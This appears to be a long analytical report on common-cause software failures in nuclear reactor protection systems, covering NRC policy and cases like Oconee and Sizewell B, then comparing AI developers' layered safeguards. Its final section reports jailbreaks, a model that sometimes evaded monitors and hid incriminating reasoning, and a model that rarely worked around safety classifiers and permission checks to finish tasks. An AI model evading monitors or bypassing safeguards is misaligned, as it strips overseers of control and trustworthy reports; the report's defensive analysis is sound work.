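The failure is "not risk significant" if it raises the frequency of core damage by less than 1 in a million per year and the frequency of a large early release by less than 1 in 10 million per year. A large early release is an escape of radioactive material big and early enough to kill people nearby before they can evacuate. A hundred reactors, each with an increase at the core-damage limit, would together add about one core-damage accident every 10,000 years.

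A failure below both limits does not need a diverse backup. The NRC staff consider ordinary design and testing processes sufficient for it, provided the application also satisfies the NRC's other principles for decisions based on risk, including adequate defence in depth and safety margins.

For one kind of event, the increase in core-damage frequency is approximately

increase = p × f × c

where p is the assumed probability of the software failure, f is the number of times per year that the event happens, and c is the probability that the event leads to core damage once the software has failed. The analyst adds up the results for all the events. The table shows how large c could be if a single event accounted for the whole increase.

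| How often the event happens | Largest acceptable c if p = 1 | Largest acceptable c if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Once in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Once in 100,000 years | 1 in 10 | No limit |

If p is 1, the plant needs very reliable alternatives for common disturbances but may need little or nothing for the rarest accidents. For example, if a large pipe breaks once in two million years, the increase stays below the limit even if core damage is certain once the software fails. A coping analysis has no such exception, because every event in the plant's accident analysis must stay within the limits, however rare. Under the risk-informed approach, an applicant might argue that the APR1400 did not need its automatic cooling signal for a large pipe break.

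With p set to 1, the applicant can rely on the accident, but not the software defect, being rare. This is sensible because engineers know much more about broken pipes than about hidden software defects.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

Even with a probability of 1, the result depends on independence, because c is too low if the defect also disables equipment that the model assumes is working. NEI told the NRC that most risk models do not include failures shared between different systems, and asked it to remove a requirement to model them. In NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the staff agreed to drop the phrase "intersystem common cause failure", but they still require the model to cover several systems if the new digital equipment combines their functions.

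This requirement matters because digital upgrades often combine functions on the same computers that used to have separate equipment. Dennis Bley, a consultant to the advisory committee, suggested at the 2022 meeting that this integration was the main concern, more than any general tendency of digital systems to fail together.

The model must also include the software failure's effects on operators. NEI wanted to consider only the actions operators would take to compensate for the failure. The staff insisted on including every operator action the failure could affect, because a defect that gives false readings might also interfere with tasks unrelated to the backup.

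Finally, assuming a probability of 1 is cautious only if the analyst has chosen the right failure, since a partial failure can do more harm than a complete one. The limits also apply to each shared failure separately, so a plant could have several that each pass, and reviewers also need to check the total.

### The dispute over manual controls

Since 1993, the fourth point of the Commission's policy had required independent displays and manual controls in the main control room. NEI wanted to let applicants use risk estimates to decide what they needed under this point too. The staff refused in SECY-22-0076 because the fourth point explained how to comply with existing regulations and operators without independent controls could not take over if the software failed. An owner with special circumstances could still ask for an exemption.

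The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) went further than the staff in defending manual controls. In its letter to the NRC's chair, *SECY-22-0076, “Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures”* (2022), the committee called the risk-informed approach reasonable but also wanted plants to have software-independent manual backups for shutting down the reactor and starting emergency equipment.

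The committee gave examples of failures that software makes possible. A processor can lock up without warning or fail to finish all its safety tasks in time. A program may also contain functions that nobody intended to use. A switch wired directly to the equipment would work in all these cases, and probably in others that nobody has thought of. The industry's argument about complexity is also weaker for switches, since a few of them are much simpler than a second automatic system.

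The committee considered a sound design with several independent divisions the main protection. It did not think manual controls were enough by themselves, because operators would be too slow after a large pipe break.

The committee also worried that the new policy would cause confusion about the old one. SECY-22-0076 did not mention the detailed instructions for manual controls, such as hardwiring, that the Commission had kept as general guidance in 1993. When the committee asked, the staff confirmed that earlier positions would still apply unless the new paper changed them. The committee recommended that the Commission say so explicitly.

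### What the Commission decided

The Commission approved the expanded policy on 25 May 2023, with several changes. NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* shows the edits to the four points. Applicants could use best-estimate methods, a risk-informed approach, or both. The staff had written that an assessment "may" demonstrate that a shared failure is preventable, manageable or not risk significant, and the Commission tightened this to "must".

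On manual controls, the commissioners gave the industry much of what the staff had refused. They described the functions the controls must cover as "risk-informed" and added a sentence allowing an applicant to propose a different approach if the plant is just as safe. The applicant no longer needs to present such a proposal as a departure from the policy.

The advisory committee was less successful. The four points omit the earlier guidance on hardwired controls, and Revision 9 states that the controls do not have to be hardwired. The committee's recommendation would have given reviewers a clearer basis for asking an applicant why a manual control depended on software, without requiring hardwiring.

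### The arguments over Revision 9

The staff published a draft of Revision 9 in October 2023 to put the new policy into practice. NEI was the only organisation to comment. The table gives some of its requests and the staff's decisions.

| NEI's request | The staff's decision |
|---|---|
| Limit the guidance to important safety systems | Refused, because the Commission's policy covers digital control systems in general |
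| Consider only failures that stop a safety function from working | Refused, because other failures may matter in some designs |
| Stop requiring independent confirmation that an analysis of hazards is correct and complete | Partly accepted; the applicant must show that the analysis is "sufficiently correct and complete" |
| Mention a watchdog timer as an alternative to diversity | Accepted |
| Delete a statement that backup controls outside the main control room cannot satisfy the fourth point | The staff disagreed, but replaced the statement with a more flexible one |
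| Allow best estimates of the probability of a shared failure | Refused |

The last request was the most important. NEI expected its own guidance to begin with a software failure probability of 1, but did not want the NRC to make this a criterion for approval. It wanted applicants to be able to use a realistic probability if they could justify it. NEI gave the example of fires in nuclear plants, which are often modeled with pessimistic assumptions already. If the analyst also assumes that the software is certain to fail, the combined result may greatly exaggerate the risk, and an owner might then spend money on a backup that does little for safety.

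The NRC staff replied that the available data could not support a best estimate. But they pointed out that reviewers had some discretion to accept "conservative values less than 1", and that they might consider best estimates in future if experience provided enough confidence.

### Does a value below 1 weaken the answer?

An applicant who uses a value below 1 must show that the plant has adequate defence in depth for that value. The applicant must also examine how the assumption affects the uncertainty of the result and the NRC's other principles for decisions based on risk. Revision 9 does not set a minimum value or explain how to choose one. Its criteria for these calculations also omit the staff's 2022 statement that they could not approve numerical arguments based on better design.

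The exception is defensible in itself, because showing that a probability is below some high value takes much less evidence than estimating it accurately. If a system has passed thousands of realistic tests, it almost certainly does not fail half the time, even if nobody knows whether the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Dorman had already said in a footnote that applicants could justify cautious values with quantitative or qualitative analysis.

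However, the calculated risk is proportional to the probability the applicant assigns to a shared failure. Suppose a probability of 1 would increase the frequency of core damage by 50 in a million per year, fifty times the limit. With a probability of 1 in 100, the increase is 0.5 in a million per year, and the failure is no longer risk significant. The applicant has reached this result without changing the plant or adding a backup, in effect by arguing that the defect is too unlikely to matter.

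The exception therefore weakens the staff's answer, and how much depends on the reviewers. Calling a value conservative requires a good reason to believe that the true probability is lower, but the staff have said that the evidence about these probabilities is poor. A value of 1 in 2 would be easy to defend for a well-tested system but would rarely change the outcome. A value low enough to change it often, such as 1 in 1,000, would be much harder to defend.

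A reviewer could deal with this by asking for two more numbers. One is the increase in risk when the probability is 1. The other is the highest probability at which the failure would still pass, which is just under 1 in 50 in this example. The reviewer could then judge whether the evidence shows that the software would fail less often than that. The requirement for defence in depth also gives the reviewer grounds to ask what would protect the plant if the number were wrong.

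### The return of IEEE 603

In December 2025, the NRC again proposed to update the binding edition of IEEE 603, this time to the 2018 edition. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) explains that only one sentence of the new clause on common-cause failures would be a legal requirement. That sentence says designers "shall address" common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function, whether they come from software or any other source.

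The rest of the clause describes ways to meet the requirement, and the NRC would treat it as guidance. The agency reasons, sensibly, that the list of methods is incomplete and leaves out the options the Commission added in 2023. The rule would partly fill the gap that staff members complained about in 2015, but it would not require diversity, since an applicant could meet the requirement with any method the NRC accepted.

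In the explanation that accompanies the rule, the NRC staff also agree that finding a "very low likelihood" of a shared failure could count in favour of a design as part of a risk-informed approach, as long as the applicant considers other factors too. They do not restrict this to less important systems or explain how an applicant could establish such a finding. An applicant could quote this passage when arguing that a shared failure is unlikely, and a reviewer could answer with the staff's 2022 statement that nobody can yet quantify these probabilities with confidence.

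The NRC (2026) still described the rule as a proposal in a further notice in January 2026. The public had until 17 February 2026 to comment, and the rule appears to have still been a proposal in early December 2026. The December 2025 notice names Revision 9 as the staff's guidance on shared digital failures, so the proposal did not come with a new revision.

### The wider rewriting of NRC rules

A much larger change began with Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. It directs the NRC to review its regulations and license reactors faster. The IEEE 603 proposal is separate, because the NRC started it before the order, but the agency warns that the wider review could lead to more changes.

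Some of the new rules are final. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026) describes an October 2026 rule that lets applicants use evidence from government demonstration reactors. Applicants must identify any safety-relevant differences between the demonstration reactor and their own. Later that month, the NRC finalised a rule to speed up contested licensing hearings, Newsroom America also reported. Neither rule deals specifically with shared software failures.

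Other changes were still proposals when they were reported. In July, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) covered a 553-page licensing proposal that could affect IEEE 603 directly. The proposal would let owners and applicants request alternatives to more of the requirements in the section of the regulations that makes the standard binding, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. An applicant might then find it easier to avoid a binding requirement, including the new sentence on common-cause failures. In September, the NRC proposed another broad set of changes that would give plants more freedom to use risk-informed methods.

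In November 2026, the NRC also announced a rule that would focus the advisory committee's reviews on significant safety issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman supporting the change. The committee would probably still review a digital protection system in a new kind of reactor, but it might not review a routine upgrade at an old plant, even one that put the same software in every division. In that case, it could not ask whether the operators had a switch that worked without the software.

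## How have regulators decided real reactor cases?

Few applicants have asked a regulator to approve computers for a reactor's most important safety functions. American reviewers have mostly judged whether an applicant's systems differ enough from one another, while some European regulators have insisted on a backup without software. British regulators also limit the reliability an applicant may claim for any one system.

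### Oconee

In 2003, Duke planned to replace analog equipment at Oconee, its plant in South Carolina with three pressurised-water reactors. One set of equipment shut down the reactors, and another started emergency cooling. A computer system called Teleperm XS would do both jobs, using redundant channels. The NRC had approved Teleperm XS for general use in 2000, but Duke still had to deal with the possibility that one defect would disable every channel.

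*Defense in Depth and Diversity Assessment* (Jones, 2003) presents Duke's analysis of 16 kinds of event, each with the plant's new computers completely out of action. Duke found that the plant would meet the limits in 15 of them, but that emergency cooling would start too late after a large pipe break. Duke could have added a separate automatic signal to start the low-pressure pumps, but it asked the NRC to exclude the large break instead. It argued that operators would detect a leak first and that a software failure was very unlikely to coincide with a break.

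The NRC staff also doubted Duke's answer for small pipe breaks, which relied on operators to start the high-pressure pumps within five minutes. *License Amendment Request for Reactor Protective System/Engineered Safeguards Protective System Digital Upgrade* (Baxter, 2008) describes the dispute. Duke replied that crews already trained to respond to the same warning signs within two minutes, and it calculated that even eight minutes would be soon enough. When the staff asked about a 30-minute delay in starting the pumps, Duke acknowledged that the core might be uncovered immediately if the main coolant pumps stopped after that long.

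The staff's other concern was that three of the four shutdown channels shared processors with one of the two sets of emergency cooling channels. A broken processor could therefore affect both shutdown and emergency cooling, even if the software had no defects. Ken Scarola of Nuclear Automation Engineering later argued that failures of shared hardware are much more likely than failures from design defects, and that the NRC's guidance neglected them. In the NRC's *Analysis of Public Comments on Branch Technical Position 7-19*, the staff agreed that shared hardware could cause failures but replied that other guidance covered them.

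Duke eventually agreed to install the low-pressure backup. In a telephone call on 6 April 2006, it also agreed to a high-pressure backup, which its own analysis did not require. Both backups are analog and contain no software. They start the pumps through relays downstream of the computers if two of three coolant pressure readings are low.

The backups are still not fully separate from the main system or from each other. They take their signal from the computers' pressure sensors before the computers convert it to digital form, so a software defect cannot corrupt it. However, faulty sensors could give wrong readings to both the computers and the backups. Both backups also need power to act and draw it from the same electrical panel, so losing that panel would disable both.

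Oconee's emergency power supply might also share a defect with its protection computers. The power comes from two hydroelectric units, and the governors that control them also run on Teleperm XS. Duke did not analyse a failure of these units together with the protection computers, because it reasoned that the units were not a "control system" as the NRC's guidance defined the term and did not consider the combination credible. The governors do a different job, so they may not share a dangerous defect with the protection system. But the NRC's definition of a control system is not evidence of that, and a reviewer should ask what the two applications have in common.

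The NRC approved the upgrade in January 2010, nearly seven years after Duke submitted its first analysis. Nuclear Engineering International counted 142 document submissions in the last two years of that period. The NRC said this was its first approval of a digital system that combined reactor shutdown and emergency cooling at a nuclear plant (NRC, 2010).

### Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) proposed to build diversity into the protection system itself. Its Diablo Canyon plant in California had used digital protection equipment since the 1990s and relied on operators to respond to a few kinds of accident if the software failed. In October 2011, PG&E applied to replace the equipment with two different platforms and make those responses automatic.

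One platform, Tricon, was a conventional computer system that would handle functions for which the plant already had another automatic backup. The Advanced Logic System (ALS) would handle the functions that had no such backup, which depended on coolant flow, coolant pressure and containment pressure. ALS runs no software while it operates, because its logic consists of circuits in a programmable chip. PG&E planned to use two ALS subsystems with different versions of the logic, and either subsystem could trigger the protective action.

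This claim was harder to judge than the one about Duke's analog backup. Engineers use software to design the logic in a programmable chip, so the chip can contain design mistakes. The two ALS versions also came from one manufacturer and used the same kind of chip. The weakest of the three strategies the NRC published in 2010 uses different digital architectures, such as two makes of microprocessor. Two versions of the logic on one kind of chip look less diverse than that.

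The NRC staff asked for evidence in stages. They accepted PG&E's diversity assessment in April 2011, reviewed the two platforms separately, and then examined how PG&E would use them at the plant. They concluded that the diversity within ALS was sufficient and approved the upgrade in December 2016, without requiring another automatic backup for the ALS functions.

PG&E had announced six months earlier that it would close the plant, and it appears never to have installed the system. The design has still been influential. *Update on Common-Cause Failure Experience and Mitigation Practices* (Wood, Muhlheim and colleagues, 2013) included it among 11 examples from nuclear plants, the only one from the United States. But because there is no operating record from Diablo Canyon, the approval shows only what persuaded the reviewers.

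### Limerick

Limerick, in Pennsylvania, has two boiling-water reactors. In September 2022, its owner, Constellation, applied to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital protection system. Schumacher's *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (2024) explains that a diverse protection system would run separately on Ovation, the computer platform for the plant's ordinary controls.

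The main reason for doubt was that the upgrade would combine so much that one defect could affect several safety functions at once. Besides the diverse protection system, Constellation also planned to use Ovation for the equipment that responds when the control rods fail to go in, and for the aids that automate some of the operators' tasks. An Ovation defect could disable all of these together, so a reviewer should not count them as independent backups.

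Constellation first asked for a separate, early decision on its coping analysis but withdrew the request in 2022, and the analysis became part of the main review. While revising it, Constellation found that a protective trip on high water level used a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer. The trip was independent of the new protection system, but an analyst who counts it as a backup must also consider defects in that controller.

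The review took more than three years, and NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) lists 30 supplements to the application. The approval has a condition that Constellation proposed. Before Unit 1 restarts with the new system, the company must finish testing whether important components can withstand earthquakes, their operating environment and electromagnetic interference. Each of these could make several pieces of hardware fail together, but the tests would not normally reveal a software defect.

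The NRC approved the upgrade on 2 January 2026 and issued a correction to the approval in February. According to NRC (2026), Limerick is the first operating plant allowed to replace several analog safety systems with one digital system. Constellation (2026) puts the cost of the whole modernisation at $167 million. In July, Constellation's *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply RICT Applications* (2026) requested a further change to rules that use risk estimates to set how long equipment may be out of service.

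### The EPR

The EPR is a large pressurised-water reactor designed by the French company AREVA and its partners. In 2009, companies were building EPRs in Finland and France, and AREVA and the French utility EDF wanted permission to use the design in Britain. Its main protection system ran on Teleperm XS, as at Oconee. Most ordinary controls, and some functions important to safety, ran on a Siemens platform called SPPA-T2000, so the designers could claim that the platforms were different.

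The British, French and Finnish regulators did not think this made the systems independent. In a joint statement on 2 November 2009, they said the original design had too many complex connections between the safety and control systems. If a safety system exists partly to protect against a control failure, the two must not fail together. Even very different computers can fail together if one depends on data from the other.

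All three regulators asked for changes, but they reached different conclusions about what the design needed.

| Country | What changed | Backup without software? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Fewer connections that could carry a fault into the protection system, and lower reliability claims for the computers | Yes, a "non-computerised safety system" | Design accepted in December 2012 |
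| Finland | Greater separation between the systems | Yes, a hardwired backup | Overall design of the control and safety systems approved in 2014 |
| France | More evidence about SPPA-T2000, and essential functions on Teleperm XS in case SPPA-T2000 failed | No | Regulator's reservations lifted in April 2012 |

In the French design, each platform partly protects against a defect in the other, but both rely on software. The British and Finnish backups could help even if both computer platforms failed. But the owners have to design, test and maintain another system, and reviewers have to check each new connection to the plant's equipment.

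In June 2013, regulators working through the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, issued a common position on software common-cause failures in digital safety systems. Thomas Gurdziel, a member of the public, later asked why every reference in the draft of Revision 8 was American and suggested learning from France, China, South Korea, Russia and Canada. The NRC staff cited the common position in response.

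The staff replied that one of the American references already drew on international standards, and that their guidance was consistent with the common position. They left the list unchanged. Their answer was reasonable, but consistency with a common position does not settle how much diversity a plant needs. The three European regulators had agreed on what was wrong with the EPR but disagreed on whether it needed a backup without software.

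### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, Britain's only pressurised-water reactor, began supplying electricity in 1995. Its primary protection system uses microprocessors and about 100,000 lines of software. The original aim was to show that this system would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands.

The British inspectors doubted that anyone could justify such a low figure for such complex software. They asked for evidence of excellent development and for checks by people outside the development team, including analysis of the finished code and tests with many simulated demands. The plant also has a secondary protection system that uses hardwired magnetic logic and no software.

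In the end, the safety argument relied on a figure of 1 failure in 1,000 demands for the primary system. This was much easier to support than 1 in 10,000, because it needs only about a tenth as many demands without a failure. The weaker claim was acceptable because there was also a secondary system.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British reactors, still limits such claims. Its *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014) advise that a claim about CCFs should generally be no better than 1 failure in 100,000 demands. ONR considers this the best figure that existing data and methods can support for a simple system, and it expects a worse figure for a complex or new one. Guidance shared by several European regulators recommends extreme caution about any claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands for a single software-based system.

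Suppose a fault happens once in 10 years, and the applicant wants it to go unprotected no more than once in 10 million years.

| Protection | How often the fault would go unprotected |
|---|---|
| One computer system that fails 1 time in 10,000 | Once in 100,000 years |
| One simple system at ONR's limit of 1 in 100,000 | Once in 1 million years |
| The computer system and a second system that fails 1 time in 1,000, if they are independent | Once in 100 million years |

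The applicant can't reach the target by adding more divisions with the same software, because the limit applies to the system as a whole. The applicant has to make the fault rarer or add a different system. The regulator can apply the limit without knowing the true probability of a shared defect, which helps when nobody can measure that probability.

The limit is a judgement, though, and a system at the limit could still be less reliable than the applicant claims. The last row of the table also multiplies the two failure rates, which is valid only if the systems fail independently, and a limit on each system does not ensure that.

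### When can the probabilities be multiplied?

*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to justify multiplying probabilities in some cases. The argument applies to a complex system, A, with a backup, B, that is simple enough to have a good chance of containing no defects.

Let p be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let q be the probability that B contains any defect that could make it fail. Then

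P(both fail) ≤ p × q

The reasoning has three steps:

1. Both systems can fail on the same demand only if B has a defect.
2. B either has a defect or does not, whichever demand arrives. If we already know p, learning that B has a defect does not change the probability that A will fail on the next demand.
3. The probability that A fails and B has a defect is therefore p × q. Even a defective B will work on some demands, so the probability that both fail is no higher than this.

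Littlewood and Rushby multiply A's failure rate by the probability that B has any defect, which is usually much larger than B's failure rate. This avoids the problem of shared hard inputs that Eckhardt and Lee identified.

In the earlier example, each version failed on 0.5% of inputs and both failed together on 0.25%. If we know that B is defective, q is 1 and Littlewood and Rushby's limit is 0.5%, which is above the true 0.25%. If there is only a 1 in 100 chance that B has any defect, the limit falls to 0.005%.

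The difficulty is that nobody knows p and q exactly, and one mistake could make both estimates too low. For example, engineers might misunderstand an accident and write the wrong requirement for both systems. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a third number, C, for the probability that something undermines both systems. If we assume the worst whenever that happens, the limit becomes

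P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q

If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100, their product is 1 in 100,000. But if C is 1 in 10,000, the limit is about 1 in 9,000. The shared mistake then accounts for most of the risk, so making B even simpler would hardly reduce it.

An applicant can make a good case for a low q if B is something like a four-input voting device, because engineers can test every combination of inputs. Mathematical proof may also help with somewhat more complicated devices. Justifying a value for C is much harder, because the applicant has to estimate the chance of a mistake nobody has noticed. The argument covers only design defects, so the applicant still has to add the chance that a part of B breaks.

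### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Examples | Main cost | What it catches well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the designs differ enough | Diablo Canyon, Limerick | Long reviews that depend on expert judgement | Obvious sharing of software, hardware or tools | Different designs that fail on the same inputs |
| Use a backup without software | Oconee, and the British and Finnish EPRs | Extra equipment, testing and maintenance | Software defects, including ones nobody has imagined | Wrong requirements, shared sensors and shared power |
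| Limit the reliability claim | Sizewell B | Sometimes a second system, even if the first is very reliable | Overconfidence about a single system | Dependence between the first system and the second |

Judging differences gives designers the most freedom, but applicants may find it hard to predict what will satisfy the reviewers. Scarola asked the NRC staff to define "adequate diversity" as enough to stop a shared defect from being triggered in both systems at once. The staff declined so that reviewers and designers could consider each system's details. That was reasonable, since no general measure of diversity exists. But flexible criteria also make it harder for outsiders to check whether reviewers have treated two applicants alike.

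Requiring a backup without software is usually the best of the three for the most serious accidents. A reviewer can confirm that a relay contains no software much more easily than that two programs share no defect. However, some protective functions may be too complicated for relays or analog circuits. The backup's sensors, power supplies and commands also need the same scrutiny as those of any other backup.

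A limit on reliability claims works best when combined with another approach. At Sizewell B, the reliability claimed for the computers was modest, so the plant needed a second system for common faults. That system was hardwired, which gave inspectors good reason to think that a software defect would not disable both. The Oconee decision was similar in practice, although American policy set no numerical limit and would have allowed a digital backup.

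The costs of these approaches are easier to compare than the harm they prevent. There is no publicly known accident in which one of these backups was needed after a shared software failure, so we cannot tell from the decisions which regulator chose the right amount of protection.

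## What do AI developers claim, and what do regulators ask them to show?

AI developers explain their safeguards in two main kinds of document. A system card describes one model's abilities, the tests the company ran and the protections it added. A safety framework sets out how the company decides whether its models are safe enough to release. Applicants for nuclear reactor approval write similar documents, but they submit them to a regulator that can reject the application. An AI company usually decides for itself whether to release a model, and publishes its reasons when it does.

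OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to claim that their safeguards are statistically independent, or to multiply their failure rates together. OpenAI comes closest, because it says it tries to make its safeguards less correlated.

### The wording of the claims

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI calls its protection "defense in depth". It trains the model to refuse, monitors conversations as they happen, investigates suspicious accounts later, and reserves the most sensitive abilities for approved users.

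For biology, OpenAI adds that it keeps the model's refusal training separate from its classifiers and later checks "to decorrelate our safeguards". Two safeguards are correlated if they tend to fail on the same requests, so this is a modest claim about independence. OpenAI says what it did and what it hoped to achieve, but not how much correlation remains. It does not make the same claim when it describes Astra's cybersecurity training.

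Separate training probably helps, but the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately and their programs still did not fail independently. A model and a classifier trained on separate examples may still miss the same request if both sets leave out the same danger.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model sold in two forms with identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Approved users can get Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Because the weights are the same, any extra protection in Fable must come from outside the model, mainly from classifiers.

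Anthropic supports its case for Fable with a safety margin. It set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless requests so that they would miss fewer harmful ones, and it reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. A wider margin helps whether or not the safeguards are independent, but it helps less against requests that the classifiers don't recognise as related to cybersecurity.

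Google DeepMind (2025) made a different kind of claim about defending against instructions that attackers hide in web pages or emails. It recommended "defense-in-depth" with a hardened model, classifiers and limits on the surrounding system. It acknowledged that no model is completely immune and said its goal was to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex". This is easier to defend than a claim that an attack would succeed only if several safeguards failed for unrelated reasons, because a second safeguard can make attacks harder even if it shares many weaknesses with the first. It is also a weaker claim, since a determined attacker may be willing to spend the extra time and money.

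### What the safeguards share

The system cards reveal several connections between safeguards, although the companies don't present them as threats to independence.

Safeguards can be connected by relying on the same model. OpenAI uses activation classifiers, which look for signs of danger in the numbers that the model computes while it writes an answer. Google uses a similar tool, called a probe, in Gemini. If a jailbreak gets the model to help even though the model still represents the request internally as dangerous, an activation classifier can catch what the refusal training missed. But if the model does not represent the request as dangerous, nothing triggers a refusal, and the classifier may have nothing to detect. Activation classifiers may therefore provide diversity against the first kind of attack but very little against the second.

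*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes work best when paired with a language model given written instructions to act as a classifier. The improvement suggests that the two make somewhat different mistakes, but it does not show that their mistakes are unrelated. Two safeguards can share most of their failures and still work slightly better together than either does alone.

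Safeguards can also depend on each other because of the order in which they act. OpenAI's misuse monitor has two tiers. Fast classifiers flag conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model called a safety reasoner then decides whether to block the answer. The reasoner checks only what the classifiers flag, so both tiers have to work. If the classifiers flag 95% of harmful conversations and the reasoner blocks 95% of those, the monitor misses about 1 in 10. Two independent safeguards with the same scores would miss only 1 in 400 if either could block an answer alone. The two tiers reduce cost and false alarms, but they count as one safeguard, and OpenAI sensibly evaluates them as one system.

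The safety reasoner is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a family of models that OpenAI released for applying written safety policies. OpenAI does not name the base model behind the reasoner in Astra's monitor, so outsiders cannot tell how much it has in common with Astra. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the reasoner's internal predecessor a score of only 52.2% on a hard test of applying several policies to the same text, though this was the best result of the six models compared.

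Monitoring a model for misbehaviour raises a more worrying problem, because the model can influence what the monitor sees. OpenAI checks Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The company calls good alignment the main protection and monitoring "an additional layer". But its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A badly aligned model might therefore defeat both safeguards by choosing a harmful action and leaving the reason out of its chain of thought.

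Anthropic found a connection closer to a cascade, in which one failure causes another. In rare cases, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases and a few related ones made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic found no sign that the model had a goal of its own. Even so, unlike a reactor pump, the model can work around its safeguards, so a classifier cannot be fully independent of it.

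The number of safeguards also depends on how a customer reaches the model, so a regulator would need a separate account of the safeguards for each product. OpenAI does not apply its misalignment monitor to Astra through one of its older programming interfaces. For some requests through another, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the work. The monitor also runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

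### Scores for one safeguard and for the whole system

Most of OpenAI's published scores describe a single safeguard. The company says its jailbreak tests attack the model directly, without the other safeguards, and measure "one layer of robustness". The table compares three of these scores with a test that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran on a safeguarded version of the model.

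| Requests | What the testers evaluated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity jailbreaks | The model alone | 91.5% refused |
| Jailbreaks for severe biological harm | The model alone | 98.2% refused |
| OpenAI's test set of severe biology requests | The model alone | 99.8% answered safely |
| Biology requests that SecureBio thought the system should refuse | A safeguarded configuration | 82.9% refused |

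The safeguarded version did worse than the model alone, but the requests were different, and SecureBio may have wanted refusals where OpenAI's policy allows an answer. When SecureBio tested the previous model, it noted that the answers that got through varied a lot in how dangerous they were. We therefore cannot conclude that 17% of seriously dangerous requests succeed.

The comparison does show why multiplying the published scores would be a mistake. If we combined the model's 99.8% with a monitor that caught, say, 90% of harmful requests, we would predict that 1 in 5,000 gets through, but about 1 in 6 of SecureBio's requests did. Much of that gap may come from disagreement about what is harmful, which is a shared cause of failure if every safeguard follows OpenAI's policy.

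Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates the company's misuse safeguards separately for coverage and for robustness against attackers. The distinction is useful because a classifier may cover every dangerous topic and still be easy to fool. But neither measurement shows whether the requests that fool one safeguard also fool the next.

### What the argument needs

Developers do not need perfect independence for their argument to work. For two safeguards that can each stop a request,

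P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

This is true whether or not the safeguards are independent. The developer needs the last term to be low, so B must work well on the requests that get past A. B's score on ordinary harmful requests is not enough to show that it does.

Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful requests in general. If it also misses 5% of the jailbreaks that Astra fails to refuse, then 0.085 × 0.05 = 0.4% of all the jailbreaks get past both, or 1 in 235. If it misses half of them because the same tricks work on it, about 4% get past both, or 1 in 24. If each attempt is unrelated to the last, an attacker who kept trying new jailbreaks would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 160 attempts in the first case and 16 in the second. A good attacker learns from failures and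 would probably need fewer.

The number of attempts matters because OpenAI also bans accounts. If it usually bans an attacker within 50 attempts, the ban provides a lot of protection in the first case but little in the second. Overlap between two safeguards can therefore make a third less effective, even if the third works as designed.

OpenAI also argues that a single bad answer is less worrying because somebody making a biological weapon would need help with many steps. Suppose the attacker needs five answers and has a 1 in 10 chance of getting each. If those chances are unrelated, the attacker gets all five only 1 time in 100,000.

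This is also a claim of independence, but between requests instead of safeguards. It fails if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests without being redesigned. The attacker then needs to succeed only once to get all five answers. OpenAI treats universal jailbreaks as especially important and thinks that some probably exist for any model of this type. The argument about many steps is still reasonable for attackers who lack such a jailbreak, and account bans may stop some of those who have one.

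### Independent testers are not independent safeguards

The word "independent" appears often in these documents, but it usually describes people. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has several sections on "independent external safety testing". An independent tester has no stake in the result, or at least does not work for the developer. That makes the evidence more believable, but it does not make the safeguards any less likely to fail together. Two safeguards may share every weakness or very few, whether an impartial tester or the developer's own staff tests them.

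OpenAI gave four private organisations special access to attack Astra's safeguards. The organisations could see which stage of the system had blocked each attempt, and OpenAI asked them to submit records of their attacks. Such records could show how often an attack got past one safeguard before another stopped it, or got past several. OpenAI instead reports the overall result, that none of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

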